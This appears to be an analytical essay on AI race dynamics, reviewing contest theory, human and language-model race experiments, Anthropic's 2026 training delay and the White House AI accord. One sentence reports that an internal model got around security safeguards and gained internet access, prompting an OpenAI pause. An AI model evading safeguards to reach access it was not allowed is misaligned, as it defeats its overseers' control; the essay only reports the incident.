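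Throwing first gives a darts player a small head start. Underdogs who threw first scored about 0.7 points more, while favorites' scores did not change significantly. In the lottery contest, a player with a modest head start reduces effort. The underdogs' improvement therefore fits a difference-form contest better, because there a closer match makes effort more worthwhile. The throwing order is not random, because players decide it by each throwing one dart at the center of the board. Brox and Goller adjust for skill and experience, but a player who wins that throw may be playing better than usual that day.

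They also discuss Brown (2011), which used a superstar's unexpected absence from golf tournaments and found that the superstar's presence could hurt other players' performance. Like the underdogs' results in darts, this supports the idea that a strong rival discourages weaker ones. But the study concerns the effect of the superstar taking part, not the effect of the superstar working a little harder.

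### People in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played competing companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players did not know when it would end.

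The company in front at the end won 100 units, but it could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A company that lost the race faced no such risk.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether people chose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, and whether a general willingness to take risks predicted Unsafe choices. They found no evidence of either. Their results about the rival's behavior and race position come from exploratory analyses, so they are less certain than results from a planned test.

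The clearest pattern is that players copied each other. In the simpler statistical models, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. This resembles strategic complements on both sides, but players may also have been retaliating or following what seemed normal in that race.

The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, is less robust. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. This estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance when the model leaves out the player's first choice in the race (p = 0.113). When the player had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, the estimates instead show each step of lead raising the odds by about 20%. Models that estimate one effect of position across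 all these situations do not show that players who are behind choose Unsafe more often.

Dixit's result is instead about whether players who are ahead respond differently to a change by the rival than players who are behind. Among players who had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe choice by the rival multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 2.3 for a player one step ahead and about 1.5 for a player one step behind. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the player behind still followed its rival instead of doing the opposite.

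A second model, which allows for differences between pairs, comes closer to Dixit's pattern. A rival's Unsafe choice was associated with roughly double the odds that a player one step ahead would choose Unsafe, and with about 10% lower odds for a player one step behind. The difference is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). Together, these results weakly suggest that a player's position affects the response to a rival. None of the estimates isolates the effect of a change in the rival's behavior, because each choice depended on what had happened earlier in the race, including the player's own influence on the rival.

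The rules also gave players who were far behind a reason to choose Unsafe that had little to do with catching up. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, one more Unsafe choice adds 6.7 percentage points to the chance of a setback. For a player certain to win, that lowers the expected payoff by at least 6.7 units, well above the 1.4 units gained by choosing Unsafe. A player certain to lose gains the same 1.4 units at no risk. A real AI laggard can still cause an accident, so its incentives may be quite different.

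### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models and added versions with three to five companies. They compared seven of the models with people in the two-player game. Each model's share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds fell between 17% and 83%. The human average was 56%.

For the larger races, they compared companies in the lead or tied for it, companies in last place, and those in between. Some prompts also included a persona, a sentence describing how the company's executive felt about risk. The results for two small OpenAI models include:

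| Model and persona | Unsafe when leading or tied | Unsafe in the middle | Unsafe in last place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no persona | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, cautious | 5.9% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-seeking | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no persona | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |

Without a persona, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was behind, but with a risk-seeking persona it did so more often when it was ahead. GPT-5.4-nano's choices hardly depended on its position.

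Pham and colleagues warn against reading the reversal as an effect of being ahead, because the experiment did not assign positions at random. A company that chooses Unsafe moves faster, so companies that often choose it tend to end up ahead. Leaders can therefore choose Unsafe more often than others even if being ahead has no effect on anyone's next choice. This may also be why winners of the two-player race had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

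Ties can create the opposite bias. If every company always chooses Safe, all of them stay tied for the lead, so all their Safe choices are counted as leaders' choices. A company can fall behind only if another has chosen Unsafe. This may explain part of GPT-5-nano's apparent response to falling behind when it had no persona. An experimenter could separate the effect of position from both biases by giving randomly chosen companies a few extra steps at the start.

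It is also unclear how well the models could follow the game. Pham and colleagues found that one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. That model is not one of the two in the table, but the result shows that a model can make a sensible-looking choice without correctly tracking who is ahead. Persona also affected the models' choices far more than position did. Moving from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking persona raised the Unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If developers ever delegate such decisions to AI agents, the agents' instructions may matter more than the state of the race.

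### Working less and gambling more

An underdog giving up is consistent with a laggard cutting corners, because effort and risk-taking are different choices. Effort improves a player's expected performance. A gamble makes the result more variable, which helps a player who would probably lose anyway and hurts one who would probably win. Cutting safety work can do both, because it frees resources for speed and may lead to either a quick success or a failed system.

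Suppose that two developers compete in a difference-form contest in which the luck gap has a standard deviation of 20. One of them can make an effort that adds 10 points to its performance, or take a gamble that doubles the standard deviation to 40 without changing its average performance. Its chances of winning are:

| Developer's position | With neither | With extra effort | With the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
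| Ahead by 20 | 84% | 93% | 69% |
| Level | 50% | 69% | 50% |
| Behind by 20 | 16% | 31% | 31% |
| Behind by 40 | 2% | 7% | 16% |

Suppose the effort and the gamble each take resources worth a tenth of the value of winning. Either is then worthwhile only if it raises the developer's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. A developer that is level with its rival makes the effort and has no reason to gamble. A developer that is 40 points behind is discouraged in Dixit's sense and gives up on the effort, which would add only 4 percentage points, but it takes the gamble, which adds 14.

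In this example, restraint by the leader could also affect the laggard's two choices differently. If the leader slows down and the gap shrinks from 40 to 20, extra effort becomes worthwhile for the laggard, as Dixit's result suggests, while the gamble is worth about as much as before. If the gap closes completely, the laggard still has reason to make the effort but no longer has reason to gamble, much as in the race model by Stafford and colleagues.

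Fernández Domingos and Han cite several tournament experiments in which people also took more risks when they were unlikely to win, though they add that this depends on the rules and on the person's earlier wins and losses. Their own game can't separate risk-taking from effort, because choosing Unsafe increases speed, immediate income and risk all at once. An experiment with separate choices for speed and risk would show whether people who fall behind work harder, take more risks or do both.

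### From players to companies and governments

The participants in these studies were individuals or language models playing for small amounts, or athletes using a physical skill. The students in Brookins and colleagues' study earned about $21 each. A company's decision to speed up involves investors, staff and chip orders placed months ahead, so its response to a rival may be slower than a player's and harder to reverse. A government may also care about an AI race for reasons absent from a game for cash, such as military security.

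The AI race experiments also leave out the shared danger that makes restraint most important. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, a setback harms only the company that took the risk, so the results can't show whether fear of a common catastrophe would make an underdog follow its rival's restraint. Players also saw their rival's latest choice, progress and accumulated risk after every round, while AI developers can keep much of this information secret.

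A better experiment would slow one randomly chosen player partway through the race and record how the other responds. The game would also include a disaster that costs both players their earnings. Outside the laboratory, the nearest equivalent would be an event that delays one developer for reasons unrelated to the race, such as a power failure at a data center. A researcher could then look for changes in the rival's computing use or hiring. But the rival would have to know about the delay, and one such event would show only how one company responded from one position in the race.

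## Two safety measures of 2026 as test cases

On September 29, 2026, six American companies signed a White House accord on auditing advanced AI. On November 30 one of them, Anthropic, announced that it had postponed training its next model. The accord doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, and the delay slows only Anthropic. To predict how rivals will respond to either measure, an analyst has to know what the developers are trying to win and who is likely to win it.

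### Who is ahead, and in which race

Anthropic appears to lead the commercial race. In a September opinion article, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) described it as currently winning, citing two consecutive profitable quarters. Kahn (2026) reported in August that it was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. It went public on November 19. The offering raised $81 billion and was the largest on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

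These figures measure sales and access to money, so they don't give Anthropic's chance of winning. Gan's calibration gives a rough idea of the lead it would need. For an even chance of winning, a lab needs a lead of nine months against two level rivals, 15 months against three and 18 against four. Five of the accord's signatories develop AI models: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. If one of them were three months ahead of its closest rival and a year ahead of the other three, its chance of winning would be 33%. If all five are serious competitors, probably none of them is the favorite.

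The answer changes if the race is only between Anthropic and OpenAI, which *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) describes as Anthropic's main competitor. Under Gan's formula, Anthropic would then be the favorite if it had any lead in arrival time.

"Winning" can also mean that one country builds powerful AI before another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that authoritarian states must not get there first. The United States leads China, but people disagree about how much time that lead gives it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead, but gives no figure for the lead. In *On Dario's Second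 Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. Both could be right, since reasonable precautions may take much less time than making the risk very small.

If Gan's formula applied to two countries, a six-month lead would give the leader a 61% chance of winning, and a two-year lead would give it an 86% chance. Gan fitted the formula to companies, so these numbers are only a guide, but either lead would make the United States the favorite. An American lab can therefore have less than a 50% chance of winning the commercial race while its country is the favorite in the national one. A competitor in California and one in China could then respond differently to the same delay.

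### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next frontier Claude model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Amodei's main reasons, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capability work to projects including alignment. Anthropic's current models remain available.

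Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei called this an experiment and proposed that the law require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days.

The effect on the pace of AI is much smaller than six weeks. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only 2 to 3 days later, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is on hold, so the run can presumably start with better methods. The 14-day wait could matter more. If it applied throughout the period of rapid progress, the same model predicts that AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by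 about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

In Gan's formula with three evenly matched labs, arriving 2 or 3 days late lowers a lab's chance of winning by less than 0.2 percentage points, and arriving four weeks late lowers it by about 1.5 points. The postponed training run therefore gives rivals very little reason to speed up or slow down.

OpenAI responded publicly within hours. In *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want labs to adopt the same limits so that cautious ones don't fall behind. OpenAI's post doesn't specify where the first limit should be or who would check it. It proposes rules that would bind everyone, and it gives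 no evidence that OpenAI will train more or less because Anthropic is waiting.

OpenAI had already slowed down before Anthropic's announcement. Kahn reported a two-week training pause in August, after a hack involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports another delay in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained internet access. Anthropic may have been following OpenAI's restraint, as a favorite or a frightened rival might, but both companies were also reacting to the same events. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had already given the speed of AI progress since the summer as a reason to slow down.

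Both companies have said that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. That doesn't show how they expect rivals to respond, because a lab that slows down usually loses ground even when its rivals also slow down a little.

Amodei expects rivals to copy Anthropic's safety practices because good practices attract staff and rivals want to hire too. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top", and the contest models leave out the hiring incentive behind it. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice influenced them, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in it. This is one executive's recollection, and it concerns safety practices more than speed, since a company could copy an evaluation program without delaying its training runs.

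Amodei also writes that being ahead accelerates the field. This is the opposite of what happens in a two-player contest where speed costs money, in which a favorite that speeds up discourages the underdog. His claim would fit a race in which laggards learn from the leader's results, as in the patent race with weak protection, or one in which risk is the main drawback of speed. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race to improve safety, and that the company could lead on safety from second place.

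### What the models predict about rivals

A longer delay would give rivals more reason to respond. If money is the main cost of speed and no lab has more than an even chance of winning, they speed up. If risk is the main cost and a catastrophe is no worse than losing, they slow down. The table shows the combined response of all the rivals to a small cut by one lab in a lottery contest between equals, after the rivals have also adjusted to one another:

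| Labs in the race | Speed costs only money | Speed costs only risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No change | Rivals cut 33% as much |
| 3 | Rivals add back 40% of the cut | Rivals cut 29% as much |
| 5 | Rivals add back 71% of the cut | Rivals cut 19% as much |

The number of labs matters most when speed costs money. When one of five equal labs cuts its effort, each rival adds only about 18% of the cut, but the four together replace most of it. When the only downside of speed is risk, extra labs weaken the helpful response, because each lab has a smaller chance of winning and so a smaller stake to protect.

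If the race is between Anthropic and OpenAI alone, OpenAI's response to a slowdown by Anthropic depends on which company is more likely to win. Suppose Anthropic has a 60% chance of winning and slows down slightly. If the only downside of speed is its financial cost, OpenAI speeds up by about 17% of the amount Anthropic slows down. If the only downside is risk, OpenAI slows down about 19% as much as Anthropic does. If Anthropic is instead the company less likely to win, OpenAI slows down in both cases.

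In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a lab behind Anthropic would already be going at full speed, so a narrower gap after the delay would not show that the lab had sped up.

### One lab's restraint in Gan's model

In Gan's model, labs compete for a commercial prize and share a risk of catastrophe. The model covers a takeoff period that starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research, and its odds of winning the prize improve the earlier it reaches the end of the period.

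When three equal labs race, each puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, and the period lasts 18 months. If a common rule sets the share that is best for the labs jointly, each puts in 0.06% and the period lasts 69 months. Progress continues even at that share because computing power in the model doubles every six months.

The gap is so large because a racing lab requires a much bigger safety gain before it will wait. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which makes up for getting the benefits later. A racing lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so it requires a reduction of 0.75 points. It would also lose ground in the contest by waiting, which raises the required reduction by another 7.5 points.

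The next table returns to Gan's case of one lab that restrains itself while two rivals respond, and adds arrival dates and odds calculated from Gan's formulas:

| Restrained lab's research share | Its arrival | Each rival's research share | Rivals' arrival | Restrained lab's chance of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if all three had the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 18 months | 50% | 18 months | 33% | 75% | 75% |
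| 10% | 28 months | 46% | 18.5 months | 19% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 33 months | 44% | 18.7 months | 14% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 69 months | 35% | 20.1 months | 1% | 57% | 6% |

The rivals slow down in response, but even when the restrained lab almost stops its capability research, they arrive only about two months later than they otherwise would have. If they hadn't responded at all, the risk would have been about 61%. So of the 18-point fall in risk, the lab's own restraint accounts for 14 points and its rivals' response for 4. The lab gives up nearly all of its chance of winning, which is why Gan concludes that labs would not honor a voluntary pledge to keep to the common share.

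If one lab slows down slightly, whether its rivals slow down too depends on how large the prize is compared with what a lab keeps if it loses. The slowdown raises each rival's chance of winning towards one half, so another month of head start improves its odds by more. But the rival also has more to lose in a catastrophe, especially if most of its value depends on winning.

Suppose that each lab is worth 1 if it loses, and that restraint by one of three equal labs raises a rival's chance of winning from 33% to 40%. If winning adds 1 to a lab's worth, the rival's contest incentive to arrive earlier rises by 3%, so the rival speeds up. If winning adds 9, the incentive falls by 6%, so the rival slows down.

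Gan's condition for equal labs simplifies if the prize is expressed as a share of everything the labs have at stake. With N labs, rivals follow a small cut when this share is above

(N − 2) / (N − 1)

The threshold is one half for three labs and three quarters for five. Gan assumes three labs and a share of exactly one half, so the baseline is at the threshold, where rivals don't respond to a small cut. They slow down in the table because the cuts there are larger and raise their chances of winning well above a third. If the prize were slightly smaller, they would speed up in response to a small cut. Whether rivals speed up or slow down after a modest delay such as Anthropic's therefore depends on a value that Gan assumed without estimating it.

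The value of the losing labs would be evidence of how large a share of the total the prize for winning is. If companies in second and third place can expect large and lasting revenues, that share is smaller, and restraint by one lab is more likely to make the others speed up.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up four layers of oversight:

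- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of board members to review what the audits find

They also agreed to hold regular meetings on safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though it says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

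The accord applies to every signatory, but each company still chooses its own speed, so it is not a common rule on effort. In Gan's model, it therefore leaves the race as fast as before. A law that made the four layers compulsory would have the same limitation.

The audits could still reduce risk by making companies do more safety work. Gan tests how much this could achieve by raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power. The labs respond by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves no computing power for customers. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the risk would fall to 4%.

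Audits might instead help safety researchers learn faster. If learning were 25% faster and labs kept their original speed, the risk would fall to 63%. But the labs respond by putting 61% of their computing power into capability research, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. This is a milder version of the earlier lottery example, where labs sped up in response to safer technology until the risk was as high as before.

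Gan finds that complete openness, like a common rule, would slow the race to the coordinated pace. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could be ahead, so speed would no longer win the prize. The accord has no such provision, and in practice labs release findings late and keep some research private. Those releases also reach foreign rivals, who are not in Gan's model.

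### How much rests on assumptions

The 18 months is an input to Gan's model. That figure, the three companies and the 75% risk are all judgments taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then sets how decisive the contest is so that this is their best choice. The 69 months is a result that depends on these inputs. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the best common rule allows more research, and by Gan's formula the takeoff period lasts about 48 months. If the takeoff period would last 36 months at full speed, the common rule extends it to 84.

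The number of labs matters too. With the same contest and the same prize relative to what a loser keeps, two labs would put 11% of their computing power into capability research, while four would put in 95%, the most the model allows. If one of the four made a small cut, the other three might not respond, because their incentive to race could weaken somewhat and still be strong enough to keep them at the limit.

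When the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no setting of the contest makes labs choose the 50% share. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5% to 10%. These surveys were not specifically about a full-speed takeoff, which is probably more dangerous, but they show that the calibration relies on a fairly pessimistic view. The model also assumes that labs start out equal, so it doesn't test whether a leader and a laggard would respond in opposite directions.

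### What would reveal the sign of a response

The public record so far consists of one delay, earlier pauses at OpenAI, a signed accord and several statements. None of this shows how one developer's speed affected another's. Anthropic chose when to delay and, in the same essay, urged governments to slow the whole industry. If OpenAI trains less in early 2027, it might be responding to Anthropic's lost time, to the argument in the essay or to the prospect of regulation.

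OpenAI's September delay is a little closer to a natural experiment, because the safeguard failure that caused it was unplanned. But the failure also gave rivals information about how dangerous advanced models are, so a rival that slowed down afterwards might have done so even if OpenAI had kept training. Anthropic's delay has less of this problem because no incident prompted it.

To identify the sign, a researcher would need:

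- Each lab's computing use over time, divided between capability research, safety and customers, along with its plans from before the rival slowed down. Release dates are too late and too irregular.
- Each lab's own estimate, made beforehand, of its chance of winning and of what it would keep if it lost.
- Records of why a lab rejected faster schedules, to show whether money or risk was holding it back.
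- Several cases in which favorites and underdogs each faced a rival's restraint, including some large enough to affect the odds.

Some of this information may become available. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure of capability, and has published its own scores. If every lab published its scores regularly, outsiders could track the gaps between labs, though they still wouldn't see effort directly. The accord's external auditors might be able to check computing records, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results. Fortune (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who wants "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of occasional decisions to slow down. If labs announced a schedule in advance, researchers could also compare what a lab did after its rival slowed down with what it had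 planned to do.

Even with good records, Anthropic's delay is probably too small to be informative. If it sets the company back 2 or 3 days and each of four equal rivals makes up 18% of that, as in the lottery contest where speed costs only money, each rival's response is only about half a day.
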